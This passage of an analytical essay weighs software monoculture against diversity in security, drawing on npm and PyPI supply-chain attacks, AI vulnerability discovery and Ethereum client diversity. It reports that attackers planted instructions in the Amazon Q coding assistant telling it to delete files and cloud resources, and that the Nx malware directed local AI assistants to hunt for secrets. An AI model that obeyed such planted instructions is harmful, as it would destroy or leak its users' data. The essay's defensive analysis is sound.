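Coding assistants may have increased the number of vulnerable React apps, but the evidence for this is circumstantial. BGD e-GOV CIRT's *Critical Remote Code Execution Vulnerability in React Server Components (CVE-2025-55182)*, an advisory from Bangladesh's government, told organisations to treat apps made with Next.js's standard starter program, or from other templates, as potentially vulnerable. An assistant can easily use that starter program when someone asks for a new web app, but so can a person, and Next.js was popular before assistants could build whole apps. A count of vulnerable addresses doesn't show who chose the framework. To find out whether assistants made a difference, researchers would need to compare AI-written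 apps with similar apps that people wrote in the same months.

### Poisoned packages

A flaw like Log4Shell most harms people who update slowly, while a malicious update most harms those who install it first.

On 8 September 2025, an attacker tricked a maintainer into giving up a password and released malicious versions of 18 npm packages that together had over two billion downloads a week. The malware tried to redirect cryptocurrency payments. Maintainers and npm removed it within a few hours, and people who traced the payments found that the attacker had made roughly a thousand dollars at most.

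A week later, attackers released a worm called Shai-Hulud. It searched developers' computers for publishing keys and used them to release infected versions of those developers' packages, which then infected more developers. CISA counted over 500 infected packages. A second version in November infected about 800 packages and copied the stolen secrets into more than 25,000 public repositories. Trust Wallet, a cryptocurrency company, said that attackers had probably used keys leaked in the second attack to publish a malicious version of its browser extension in December. They stole about $8.5 million from some 2,500 wallets, a month after the infected packages had been removed.

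A worm like this spreads through people who maintain one package and install another, so the packages don't need any code in common. A 2019 study by Zimmermann and colleagues found that installing an average npm package meant trusting 79 other packages and 39 maintainers. A list of dependencies doesn't show whether one person's laptop holds the publishing credentials for several of the packages.

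The npm worms continued in August 2026 with the attack described in *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*, published the same day, calls ChainDrop a variant of Shai-Hulud and gives a count three times as high. The two billion installs are a poor measure of the harm, because they cover a whole month and a malicious version does damage only if somebody installs it before it is removed.

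### From a security scanner to LiteLLM

The attack on LiteLLM began with Trivy, a free scanner from Aqua Security that checks software for known flaws. Many companies run it in their build pipelines, the automated systems that test and publish their code. These pipelines often hold the keys to a company's cloud accounts and to the registries where it publishes packages.

SOCRadar's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) traces the attack to late February, when an autonomous agent called hackerbot-claw exploited a badly configured workflow in the Trivy project and stole a powerful access key. Aqua replaced its keys, but not completely. On 19 March, a criminal group known as TeamPCP used the remaining access to publish a version of Trivy that copied secrets from the pipelines it ran in. The group also redirected 76 of the 77 version labels on Trivy's GitHub add-on to malicious code, so a company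 could request the version it had used for months and receive malware.

LiteLLM's pipeline always installed the newest version of Trivy. On 24 March, an attacker published two malicious versions of LiteLLM on PyPI, the Python package registry. In its *Security Update* (2026), LiteLLM said it suspected that the attacker had used a maintainer's account and that the break-in began with Trivy. The malware in one version ran whenever Python started, even in programs that never used LiteLLM. A bug made it launch copies of itself until the computer ran out of memory. Engineers investigating the crashes found the malware, which would probably have gone unnoticed for much longer without the bug.

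The two available counts of malicious downloads cover different periods. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives over 119,000 in 2 hours and 32 minutes, while FutureSearch's *LiteLLM Hack* gives 46,996 in 46 minutes. LiteLLM itself put the exposure at about 40 minutes. The counts are closer as rates, at about 780 and 1,020 downloads a minute. People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so roughly half of all installs in those periods picked up a malicious version (46% on PyPI's figures, 60% on FutureSearch's).

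Most of the rest presumably escaped because they had pinned LiteLLM, or asked for one exact version. LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-to-run copy of the program, also used pinned versions and was not affected. But many people install LiteLLM without knowing it, because another package depends on it. FutureSearch checked the 2,337 PyPI packages that depend on LiteLLM directly and found that 88% had version requirements that allowed the malicious versions.

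None of these figures counts victims, since one company's pipeline can download the same package hundreds of times a day.

News reports in August 2026 overstated the LiteLLM attack when they said it had exposed more than 2,500 organisations and 434,000 pipelines. SOCRadar examined records for 2,188 of the organisations and found that 2,085 (95%) had lost data before the malicious LiteLLM versions were published. The Trivy attack probably caused nearly all of those losses. The "434,000 pipelines" were almost certainly files. The security company Hudson Rock counted 433,909 stolen files, of which 118,829 were copies of data from build machines, according to eSecurity Planet's *LiteLLM Supply-Chain Attack Exposed Credentials Across 2,500 Organizations*.

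StepSecurity counted 78,330 different stolen secrets from 2,186 organisations, an average of about 36 each. But CloudSEK, which published the dataset, warns in its *TeamPCP Campaign Timeline* against equating exposure with confirmed compromise. A stolen key does harm only if someone uses it before its owner cancels it.

The European Commission is the best-documented victim. It received the malicious version of Trivy through its normal updates, according to CERT-EU, the cybersecurity service for EU institutions. The attackers took a key to the Commission's Amazon cloud account on 19 March, the first day of the campaign. Alerts came on 24 March, and the Commission secured the key the next day. By then the attackers had copied about 92 gigabytes of compressed data, including names, email addresses and some messages. The data came from websites that the Commission hosts for up to 71 clients,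 at least 29 of which are other EU bodies. The websites kept running.

Mercor, an AI recruiting company whose customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, told Fortune (2026) that it was "one of thousands of companies" affected through LiteLLM. OECD's *Supply Chain Attack on LiteLLM Exposes AI Data, Disrupts Industry Partnerships* (2026), a machine-written summary of news coverage, adds that Meta stopped working with Mercor after the breach. If so, one compromised package damaged a supplier shared by several competing AI developers.

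PyPI removed the malware in hours, but replacing the stolen keys took far longer. TechRadar reports that in August the security researcher Kevin Beaumont tested some of the keys and found they still worked, even though the organisation concerned insisted it had replaced them.

### AI tools as targets and carriers

In July 2025, an attacker got malicious instructions into Amazon Q, a coding assistant that nearly a million people had installed as an extension for a popular code editor. The instructions told the assistant to delete files and cloud resources. Amazon released the altered version and replaced it about a week later. The company said that a mistake in the attacker's code had stopped the instructions from running and that no customer had lost anything. That mistake seems to have been the only thing that protected customers.

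A month later, attackers published malicious versions of Nx, a build tool with several million downloads a week, and npm took them down after about five hours. The malware looked for passwords and keys. If it found an AI assistant from Anthropic, Google or Amazon on the computer, it told the assistant to help with the search. Some of the assistants refused. The malware put what it found in more than a thousand public repositories under the victims' accounts. Attackers then used stolen keys to make thousands of private repositories public. Using a less common assistant was only a partial defence, because the malware could try several assistants and also searched without them.

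Attackers compromised LiteLLM, the largest AI tool in this group, for a second time in October 2026. *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) reports that LiteLLM's staff accidentally published a file containing a master key in May. They noticed and removed the file but never cancelled the key. Months later, an attacker used it to take control of the project's code repositories and publish another version that stole passwords and keys. People downloaded this version about 49,000 times in roughly two hours. Within four and a half hours of its release, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon cloud accounts to see which AI models they could run at the owners' expense. By 26 October, no organisation had publicly confirmed a breach.

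The October downloads were well under half of PyPI's March figure, over a slightly shorter period. Perhaps more users had pinned their versions after the first attack, though the package may also have had fewer users by then.

Some defences that worked in March, or would have, failed in October. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, says that LiteLLM's release pipeline sent the malicious version to its container registries as well as to PyPI, so ready-to-run images were no longer a safe alternative. After March, LiteLLM had also adopted Trusted Publishing, a system in which a registry accepts releases from a project's own build system, so the project doesn't need a long-lived publishing key. FutureSearch had written that this would have prevented the first attack, but it couldn't prevent the second because the malicious release came from the build system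 itself.

When many projects adopt the same safeguard, a flaw in it can expose many of them at once. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes a weakness in npm's version of Trusted Publishing that exposed packages with 10 million downloads.

### When a model provider goes down

On 11 December 2024, new monitoring software overloaded the systems that manage OpenAI's servers, which took down ChatGPT and the company's developer service for about four hours. On 10 June 2025, a routine update cut some of OpenAI's servers off from its network, and users saw errors for more than ten hours.

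Developers who lost their assistants during these outages still had their code and could write by hand, switch to another provider or run an open-weight model on their own machines. Software they had already released kept working unless it called the model itself. OpenAI's customers could work normally again when its service recovered because, unlike CrowdStrike's customers, they had no broken computers to repair one by one. The lost time therefore grew roughly in line with the number of users. In the firewall example's terms, *a* is probably closer to 1 than to 2 for a short outage of this kind.

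Suppose one AI provider handles 40% of all requests and two others handle 30% each. If the first fails and its users split evenly between the other two, each suddenly has to handle two thirds more traffic than usual. The increase would be larger if all those users switched to the same provider. ChatGPT, Claude and Perplexity all had trouble on 4 June 2024, and some observers suspected that ChatGPT users had overloaded the other two, but nobody confirmed this.

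Competing providers can also depend on the same supplier. The Cloudflare outage of November 2025 made the websites of both ChatGPT and Claude hard to reach, so a developer who paid for both as a precaution could have lost access to both.

### Did monoculture cause the damage?

The incidents have little in common in how far they reached and how much harm they did.

| Incident | What the victims shared | Reach | Time to a fix or removal | Known harm |
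|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log4Shell, 2021 | A Java logging package | About 17,000 dependent packages | First fix almost at once, old copies for years | 33,000 hours of work at one US department |
| React flaw, 2025 | Server packages inside several frameworks | Over 77,000 vulnerable addresses | Four days from report to fix | Several hundred machines known |
| npm worm, November 2025 | Maintainers' keys | About 800 packages | Days | About $8.5 million at one company |
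| Amazon Q, 2025 | A coding assistant | Nearly a million installations | About a week | None known |
| Nx, 2025 | A build tool | Over a thousand accounts | About five hours | Thousands of private repositories made public |
| Trivy, March 2026 | A security scanner | Around 2,100 organisations exposed | About five hours to revoke the key | The European Commission's data, among others |
| LiteLLM, March 2026 | A package for calling AI models | 47,000 to 119,000 downloads | 40 minutes to two and a half hours | The breach at Mercor |
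| LiteLLM, October 2026 | The same package | About 49,000 downloads | About two hours | No confirmed breach |
| OpenAI outage, June 2025 | A model provider | OpenAI's users | Over ten hours | Lost working time |

The damage depended more on what the malware could reach than on how many users a component had, so monoculture doesn't explain most of it. The attacker who compromised npm packages with two billion weekly downloads made almost nothing, and the assistant with nearly a million installations did no known harm. Trivy ran where it could reach the keys to cloud accounts, which made it a far better target than a package for colouring text, even if that package has many more users.

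Most users of a poisoned component also escape harm. GitGuardian, a company that looks for leaked keys, checked the logs of about 30,000 public repositories that might have run the malicious Trivy add-on and found that 474 (1.6%) had run it. NotPetya is known to have hit a similarly small fraction of M.E.Doc customers. GitGuardian's count excludes private repositories, where companies keep most of their code.

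The rate is low because many projects run their pipelines infrequently. A project that runs its pipeline once a week at a random time has a 3% chance of running it during any particular five hours, while one that runs it every hour is certain to. Large and busy organisations are therefore more likely to be among the victims than a count of repositories suggests, and they usually have more to steal. GitGuardian's list included Microsoft, NASA and Canonical, the company behind Ubuntu Linux.

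Stolen keys explain more of the 2026 attacks than market share does. Attackers got into Trivy with a key that had not been completely replaced, probably used Trivy to get into LiteLLM, and got into LiteLLM again with a key that nobody had cancelled. An attacker can use a fairly small package the same way if somebody important installs it. A large user base made the theft more profitable, but careful handling of keys could have stopped each of these attacks at the start, however many companies used LiteLLM.

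Automatic updating determined how many people the malware reached. PyPI recommends a delay, or "cooldown", before installing new releases, and gives three days as an example. Users who followed that advice would have avoided both attacks on LiteLLM. The same delay would have been dangerous for the React fix, because attacks began within hours, so PyPI advises installing security updates sooner. That exception works only if people can tell a real security update from a malicious one.

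Users of alternatives often escaped, though the alternative was sometimes just another version of the same product. React apps that didn't run on a server were unaffected, and so were apps on the stable release of Next.js 14, which was two major versions behind. Organisations that still used the obsolete first version of Log4j also avoided Log4Shell. Old versions have their own flaws, so staying on them isn't a good defence, but these cases show that organisations with the same supplier don't always fail together.

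Choosing a different scanner was less reliable. SOCRadar's list of TeamPCP's other targets in 2026 includes Checkmarx's KICS scanner, a tool from the password manager Bitwarden and packages from the AI company Mistral. If LiteLLM's users had split evenly among ten similar packages, one poisoned release would have reached about a tenth as many of them. But a group with keys stolen from thousands of pipelines might have been able to poison several of the ten. Key theft is therefore a common cause, as earlier sections use the term, and can undo some of the benefit of having different products.

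### Studies that measure losses

The closest thing to a direct measurement is a 2023 study by the economists Crosignani, Macchiavelli and Silva of companies that bought from firms hit by NotPetya. These customers' profits fell too, and their combined drop was about four times that of the firms hit directly. Customers with fewer alternative suppliers lost more. This is good evidence that a lack of alternatives makes losses worse, but the alternatives were other suppliers, such as another shipping company, not other software.

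A 2022 simulation by Eisenbach, Kovner and Lee, based on real payment data, estimated that if a cyberattack stopped any one of the five most active American banks from making payments, 38% of the network would be affected on average. Zimmermann and colleagues' npm study measured how far an attack could spread, and Burtch's Kaggle study measured contest scores. None of the three studies measured money or working time that a company lost.

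None of these studies compares losses in industries that depend heavily on one software product with losses in industries that don't. Such a comparison would need a list of the software each company runs and a record of what each incident cost it, and companies rarely publish either. Insurers are in the best position to try, because they see the claims and can ask applicants what software they use.

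## How AI bug-finding changes the value of diversity

Even complete insurance records would mostly cover years when finding a serious new flaw took an expert weeks or months. AI systems now find such flaws with much less effort. This weakens the classic argument for diversity, that attackers have to repeat their work for every product.

### The attacker's sum

Suppose that all the targets together are worth V to an attacker, that n software variants each have an equal share of them, and that each variant costs C to attack. Breaking one variant earns V/n, so an attack pays as long as V/n is more than C. Diversity deters the attacker only if

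n > V/C.

If V is $10 million and C is $1 million, the attacker gives up once there are more than 10 variants. If AI cuts C to $10,000, the attacker gives up only once there are more than 1,000. No market for firewalls or operating systems has anywhere near that many independent products.

Rare software loses protection in the same way. A product with 1% of the users is worth $100,000 to this attacker. The attacker would ignore it at the old cost, but at the new cost could earn ten times what they spend.

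The calculation assumes that the variants are equally common and equally hard to attack, that attacks always succeed, and that breaking one variant doesn't help with the next. It also assumes that every attack is equally easy to detect and ignores the consequences of getting caught. Some of these assumptions make diversity look weaker than it is. If $200,000 of the original $1 million pays for things AI doesn't make cheaper, such as laundering money, C can't fall below $200,000 and the threshold can't rise above 50 variants. And if investigators have a 10% chance of stopping the attacker at each new variant, the attacker gets through all ten only 35% of the time, however cheap the exploits are.

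Assuming that each variant needs fresh work, on the other hand, overstates the value of diversity. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* (2026) describes a system that found many more flaws by searching other programs for ones similar to those already published. An attacker could use the same method.

Diversity limits how many organisations a single flaw can affect, even when it no longer deters attackers. Ten exploits at $10,000 each cost only $100,000, but an attacker who wants to stop every organisation at once needs all ten to work on the same day.

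### What AI systems can find

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and at first gave it only to selected companies and open-source developers because of its hacking ability. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* that the model had found unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. It also turned a set of Firefox flaws into working exploits 181 times, while the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 had done so twice in several hundred attempts.

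Carlini and colleagues also tested it on OpenBSD, an operating system with few users and a strong reputation for security. A thousand runs cost under $20,000 in total and produced several dozen findings. The most serious was a 27-year-old flaw that lets an attacker crash OpenBSD machines over a network. The run that found it cost less than $50, but nobody could have known in advance which run would succeed, so the $20,000 total is a fairer measure of what the discovery cost. A search of FFmpeg, a video library that most video services use, cost about $10,000. Turning one known Linux flaw into a working exploit cost under $1,000.

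A C of $10,000 is therefore realistic for finding flaws in some software. But these amounts cover only the use of the model, not staff or the cost of breaking into a real company and taking something valuable. A flaw that only crashes a machine is also worth little to a thief.

Other developers have similar results. OpenAI reported 24 exploits that give an ordinary Linux user full control of the machine, 34 confirmed flaws in FreeBSD and a 23-year-old flaw in OpenBSD. Help Net Security's *Google’s AI security agents found 100+ critical software vulnerabilities* reports that a tool from Google's security company Mandiant found more than 100 verified, serious flaws in two days.

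All three companies sell AI and benefit when their tools look powerful, so outside tests are useful. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about as capable as Mythos Preview, and both completed a simulated attack on a company's network, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. That network had no active defences, so the result is weak evidence of how the models would perform against companies with people watching for intruders. Newer models have overtaken both, so AI in late 2026 can probably do more than these tests show.

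Keeping the best models away from attackers gives defenders some time. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without safeguards, trail the best closed ones by four to seven months. With that lag, open models would match Mythos Preview between August and November 2026, though AISI cautions that they may not repeat its large jump in capability. The Next Web reported in May that Google had high confidence that criminals had already used AI to find and exploit a flaw in a popular open-source administration tool.

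### The HAWK case

AI can also find flaws in a design that programmers have implemented correctly. A digital signature lets a computer check who sent a message or a software update. Large quantum computers could break most of the signature schemes now in use, so in 2022 the US standards agency NIST asked for more replacements. One candidate, HAWK, was still under consideration in May 2026, according to NIST's *Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round* (2026).

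Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) describes how Mythos Preview found a much faster attack on HAWK, which had already survived two years of expert review. The model worked with a researcher who was not an expert in this kind of cryptography, and finding the attack took about 60 hours and cost roughly $100,000. The attack halves HAWK's effective key strength. For the smallest version, the expected work fell from about 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. Larger versions remain impractical to attack this way, but restoring their original strength would require doubling the key length, which would remove much of HAWK's appeal.

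Anthropic told HAWK's designers about the attack in June and published it on 28 July. A cryptographer confirmed it within about five hours, and the team withdrew HAWK roughly 17 hours after the announcement, according to Qtonic Quantum (2026). Nobody had deployed HAWK, so no system needed a replacement.

Both sides of the diversity debate can cite this case. NIST's contest concentrated attention on a few designs, so one search could find the flaw before millions of devices relied on it. If a hundred companies had each invented a private scheme, few would have received a $100,000 search. But as Encryption Consulting explains, NIST had also kept several candidates based on different mathematical problems so that one breakthrough couldn't defeat them all. Eight candidates remained after HAWK was withdrawn, and the attack affected none of them.

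Anthropic spent a similar amount on AES, the most widely used cipher of its type, which dates from 2001. Mythos Preview sped up an attack on a weakened version with 7 of the usual 10 rounds of scrambling, but the attack is still completely impractical. Two searches are little evidence, but you would expect this result if 25 years of scrutiny had left fewer flaws to find.

### Searching once and fixing once

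Defenders can run the same models as attackers, and sharing a component lets them concentrate their budget on it. With $200,000, they could run ten searches the size of the OpenBSD one on a single shared component, or one search on each of ten separate products. A single fix to the shared component would also be available to everyone who uses it.

Rarely used alternatives seem to get less protection. Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found Linux flaws that an attacker could trigger over a network, but couldn't turn any of them into a working remote attack even after several thousand scans, because Linux has several layers of defence. In FreeBSD, which has far fewer users, the model took several hours to find a 17-year-old flaw and write an exploit that gives a stranger on the internet full control of some servers. FreeBSD's kernel lacked some of the usual protections. The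 model did write Linux exploits that work for an attacker who already has an account on the machine.

The fix-once argument also depends on how many flaws a component has. Suppose one team finds 60 flaws and another, working separately, finds 50. If 30 appear on both lists, the second team found half of the first team's flaws, so it probably found about half of all the flaws in the component. That puts the total at around 100, of which the two teams have found 80. If only three appear on both lists, the total is around 1,000, and nearly 900 remain for attackers to find. Two teams with similar models may overlook the same flaws, in which case the true total is higher than this estimate.

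There is some evidence of overlap. VulnCheck found several flaws that maintainers had apparently patched before Anthropic reported them, and in one case another group had already supplied the fix. These few examples aren't enough to estimate how often this happens.

Having several implementations can also help defenders, who can find bugs by comparing them, which a monoculture doesn't allow. OpenAI's partner Trail of Bits used AI to run differential tests, like Google's on giflib, between programs that implement the same protocol. Such tests used to take weeks or months and now take days.

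### Slow fixes

Finding a flaw protects nobody until someone fixes it, and fixes lag far behind discoveries. Anthropic publishes running totals of the flaws it reports to open-source projects. The May figures below come from a copy posted by Openwall (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Projects | 281 | 680 |
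| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported, with no known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 |

Between those dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day. The backlog tripled, even though the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled. The true backlog is probably somewhat smaller, because Anthropic can miss patches that maintainers release without an announcement, and because it sent 3,225 of the reports without outside review, some of which may be false alarms. Still, if open models did catch up with Mythos Preview by November, most of these flaws were unpatched when they did.

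Maintainers are short of time. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that some asked the company to slow down. It also gives an average of two weeks to patch a serious flaw, but that average presumably leaves out the slow cases, since only 75 of the 530 serious flaws Anthropic had reported by then had patches. Checking is also slow. Mythos Preview found its AES attack in a week, but two researchers needed nearly a month to become confident that it worked.

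In *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects*, Zorz (2026) summarises a warning from six computing experts that maintainers must also judge a growing volume of AI-written contributions. A shared component can have millions of users but few people to repair it, and funding is very uneven. The Linux Foundation took in about $292 million in 2024, while the Apache Software Foundation, home of Log4j, took in about $2.4 million.

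"Fixed once" is also optimistic. As with Log4Shell, the packages that contain a faulty library often have to update one after another before users can install the fix. CyberScoop reports that in Verizon's data for 2025, the median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43. Organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws in CISA's catalogue of exploited flaws, down from 38%. These figures predate Mythos Preview, so AI-found flaws can't have caused the decline.

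Attackers often exploit flaws before organisations patch them. *Demystifying AI Exploits* (Czarniak, 2026) cites a Mandiant estimate that exploitation now begins on average seven days before a patch exists. For other flaws, attackers can study the patch to find the weakness. Suppose half of 1,000 organisations haven't installed a patch when an attacker spends $1,000 turning it into an exploit. If they all use one product, the attacker can reach 500 of them at $2 each. If they are split evenly among ten products, the same exploit reaches 50 at $20 each. The higher cost per target won't deter attackers, but the exploit won't work against the other 450 unpatched organisations.

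### When to share and when to vary

Sharing a component works best when a paid team maintains it and updates reach users quickly. Browsers come close to meeting both conditions. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in a single Firefox release after testing it with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI says that three of the Chrome flaws it found were fixed within days of appearing in the code. Sharing also makes sense for designs that few people can produce well, such as cryptography, provided the search for flaws happens before deployment.

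Suppose a product's yearly risk is proportional to its number of exploitable flaws and to how long users take to patch them. A shared product with half as many flaws as its rivals, and a patch time of 12 days instead of 43, would be about seven times safer. In the firewall example, a product had to be roughly that much safer to justify moving everyone to it at *a* = 2.

Diversity is more valuable where patches arrive late or not at all, as with many factory controllers and medical devices, and where a simultaneous failure would be especially harmful. But the alternatives also need to be searched for bugs and repaired, or they just give attackers more easy targets. A search like the one of OpenBSD costs around $20,000, which is now affordable for many smaller products. AI therefore reduces one of the main costs of maintaining alternatives, though paying people to repair the bugs it finds is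 harder.

Better data on attack costs would settle much of this. Researchers could give the same model the same budget to attack a popular product and a less common rival on a defended network, and count the failed attempts as well as the successes. If a complete attack on each variant still costs close to $1 million, a dozen variants could deter a thief seeking $10 million. If it costs $10,000, the remaining reason for variety is that it limits the damage from an attack. Researchers would also need to measure how long each product takes to get from the first report of a bug to a fix that most users have installed, because Anthropic's totals only follow fixes until the maintainer releases them.

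## Technical ways to keep alternatives working

An organisation can pay for a second program, algorithm or AI model and still find that it doesn't work when the first one fails. Engineers have several ways to keep alternatives ready, and they can also limit how many systems fail at once when everyone runs the same software.

### Several programs in use at once

Ethereum provides the best evidence on implementation diversity, which means having several independently written programs that do the same job. Ethereum is a worldwide network of computers that keep one shared record of payments. Computers called validators, whose owners have put down deposits, vote on new blocks of payments. Blocks become final when validators with at least two thirds of the deposits vote for them.

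Each validator needs two programs, called clients. An execution client processes the payments, and a consensus client handles the votes. Separate teams have written at least five of each from shared specifications.

The two-thirds rule largely determines how much harm a bug in one client can do. If the client's users hold less than a third of the deposits, the other validators can still make blocks final. If its users hold more than a third, the others can't do so until those users repair the client or switch to another. If its users hold more than two thirds and the client accepts an invalid block, they can make that block final. They may then lose much of their deposits when they try to return to the correct record.

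Four client bugs in 2024 and 2025 put the rule to the test.

| Date | Client that failed | Approximate share | Did blocks keep becoming final? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 January 2024 | Besu | 5% of execution clients | Yes |
| 21 January 2024 | Nethermind | 8% of execution clients | Yes |
| 2 September 2025 | Reth | 5% of execution clients | Yes |
| 4 December 2025 | Prysm | A fifth of consensus clients | Yes, but 18% of blocks were missing for about four and a half hours |

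During the Prysm failure, the share of validators voting fell to about 75%, not far above the two thirds that Ethereum needs to finalize blocks. By some counts, more than half of validators ran Lighthouse, another consensus client, so the same bug in Lighthouse would have stopped finalization.

These cases are weaker evidence than they look, because all four bugs hit clients whose shares were small enough to limit the damage. Geth had about an 84% share of execution clients in January 2024, and no comparable bug has hit it since. The Nethermind failure frightened some large operators into moving some of their validators off Geth. They also had a financial reason to move, since Ethereum's penalties grow when many validators fail together.

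Separate clients can also have the same mistake. In February 2025, developers tried out an upgrade on Holesky, a test network. Geth, Nethermind and Besu all had the wrong address for the deposit contract in their Holesky settings, and most validators used one of the three. Those clients accepted an invalid block that Erigon and Reth rejected, and Holesky took about two weeks to recover.

Sometimes the differences between programs cause the failure. In November 2016, Geth and a rival client, Parity, differed in whether they restored certain deleted accounts after a transaction failed. The network split into two incompatible records until the developers released fixes. If everyone had used Geth, its bug would have gone unnoticed for longer, but the network would not have split. Bitcoin's creator had warned of this risk in 2010, calling a second implementation "a menace to the network" because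 every computer has to reach exactly the same result.

That argument is strong for a shared record of payments but much weaker for most other software. Two web servers can differ in many small ways without harming anyone, because each visitor uses only one of them. Differences are dangerous when two programs must interpret the same data identically, as with the scanner and the unpacking program that read tar archives differently.

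The internet's root servers are an easier case. When someone looks up a web address, their provider's computers may need a root server to direct them to the servers for names ending in ".com" or ".org". Twelve organisations run the 13 named root servers, which have nearly 2,000 copies around the world. In 2003, the operator of one root server, K-root, switched from BIND, then the usual program, to NSD. A Dutch non-profit had written NSD from scratch, partly to add variety.

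In July 2015, BIND's developers disclosed a bug that let anyone crash a BIND server with a single packet of data. The bug did not affect NSD. Attackers don't seem to have brought down any root server with it, so the benefit of running different software remained theoretical. Four months later, attackers flooded several of the root servers with up to five million queries a second each. Some became hard to reach, but there were no known reports of errors that ordinary users could see. Spare capacity, separate operators and stored answers, which providers can keep for up to two days, did more to prevent such errors than different software did. All the root servers distribute the same list of names, so a serious error in the list would reach every one of them.

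Keeping several programs in use takes a lot of work because every team has to implement every change. Ethereum's teams also have to test each upgrade together, and one slow team can delay the rest. A root server's job is much smaller and changes less often, so a second program takes less work to maintain.

### A second compiler as a check

A second compiler can be useful even if nobody builds their products with it. In a 1984 lecture, Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described a compiler that secretly adds a back door to the programs it compiles. When it compiles a new version of itself, it makes that version do the same. Reading the compiler's source code then won't reveal the attack, because the source no longer has to contain it.

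This matters for Rust because developers normally build each version of rustc with the one before. In *Compiling Rust with GCC*, calumapplepie (2022), a reader of the Linux news site LWN, warned that a back door in an old version could have spread through every later one. Since Rust had no formal standard, such hidden behaviour would even have counted as official.

David A. Wheeler, a security researcher, developed a check called diverse double-compiling. For rustc, it works like this:

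1. Build rustc from its source code with the existing rustc, which may have a back door.
2. Build the same source code with an unrelated Rust compiler.
3. Use each of the two resulting compilers to build the same source code again.
4. Compare the two final programs bit by bit.

The programs from the first two steps will differ, because different compilers generate different machine code. But both programs come from the same source, so they should behave alike and produce identical files when they compile rustc. If the existing rustc adds a back door, only one of the final files will contain it.

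Wheeler tried this on a small C compiler in 2005, and the first differences came from ordinary bugs rather than an attack. In his 2009 dissertation, he checked a version of GCC using Intel's compiler as the second compiler, and showed that the method detected a Lisp compiler he knew to be corrupted.

Rust has a suitable second compiler in mrustc, which is written in C++ and is largely one programmer's work. In 2022 it could build rustc 1.54. Nine newer versions had come out by then, and reaching the latest meant building each in turn. Because mrustc has no borrow checker, it is unsuitable for building products, but for this purpose it only has to compile rustc's source code correctly, and that code can be assumed to be correct Rust. GNU Guix, an operating-system project, already uses mrustc to build Rust from source.

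Other readers in the LWN discussion argued about how much the comparison proves. One pointed out that an attacker could corrupt both compilers, or the C++ compiler that builds mrustc, so a match makes a back door less likely but doesn't rule it out. Another replied that you could start with a tiny program written in machine code and build up to a trusted C compiler. The first reader answered that this amounts to building all your own tools, as Thompson had advised.

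Attacks like Thompson's are rare, though a virus called Induc did something similar in 2009. It infected a library that came with the Delphi compiler, so that every program built on the computer carried the virus. The check takes little work overall, because a few specialists can do it and publish the result for everyone who uses the same files. But the check only shows that a compiler matches its source code. It would not have found the seven-year-old bug in rustc, which was in the source code. The unfinished gccrs compiler might help with bugs of that kind, except in the parts its developers plan to share with rustc.

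### A standardised backup

Two computers can switch to a backup encryption method only if both support it, so standards bodies have to choose and publish the method long before anyone needs it.

NIST's two main standards for resisting quantum computers are ML-KEM, which lets two computers agree on a secret key, and ML-DSA, which produces digital signatures. Both rely on module lattices. Roughly speaking, breaking either one requires solving a large set of equations that contain small random errors. A breakthrough in solving such equations could weaken both at once.

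NIST chose HQC as a backup for ML-KEM on 11 March 2025, according to its *Post-Quantum Cryptography*. To break HQC, an attacker has to remove random errors from a coded message without knowing the secret that makes this easy. Dustin Moody, who leads the project at NIST, said the agency wanted a backup with a different mathematical basis, according to Help Net Security's *NIST selects HQC as backup algorithm for post-quantum encryption* (2025). He also advised organisations to keep moving to ML-KEM.

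NIST also considered two other candidates based on error-correcting codes, BIKE and Classic McEliece. BIKE needed less data than HQC, but NIST was less sure how often its decryption would fail, and failures can reveal a key. Classic McEliece is older and has withstood decades of study, but its public keys take up hundreds of kilobytes. A fourth candidate, SIKE, used unrelated mathematics. In July 2022, a few weeks after NIST moved SIKE to the next round of the contest, two researchers broke one version in about an hour on a single processor core. SIKE and HAWK are good reasons to keep a backup algorithm and to test it for years before relying on it.

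At the lowest security level, HQC needs about four times as much data as ML-KEM to agree on a key. It also may not be fully independent of ML-KEM, because both methods hide information by adding errors to equations and both use extra mathematical structure to keep their keys small, though the structure is different.

The backup, HQC, is also late. NIST expected to publish a draft standard for it within about a year. *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (Moody, Perlner and colleagues, October 2026) sets out NIST's plan for replacing its older standards. *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (Bureaucracy Times, 2026) reports that this plan still lists HQC as under development and that NIST has no current plans for another key-exchange backup.

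Signatures already have a finished alternative, SLH-DSA, which relies on hash functions instead of lattices. A hash function turns data of any length into a short fingerprint. Computers already use hash functions widely, so cryptographers have studied them for a long time. The main drawback of SLH-DSA is that its signatures are larger, at 7,856 to 49,856 bytes compared with 2,420 to 4,627 for ML-DSA.

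### What the NSA allows

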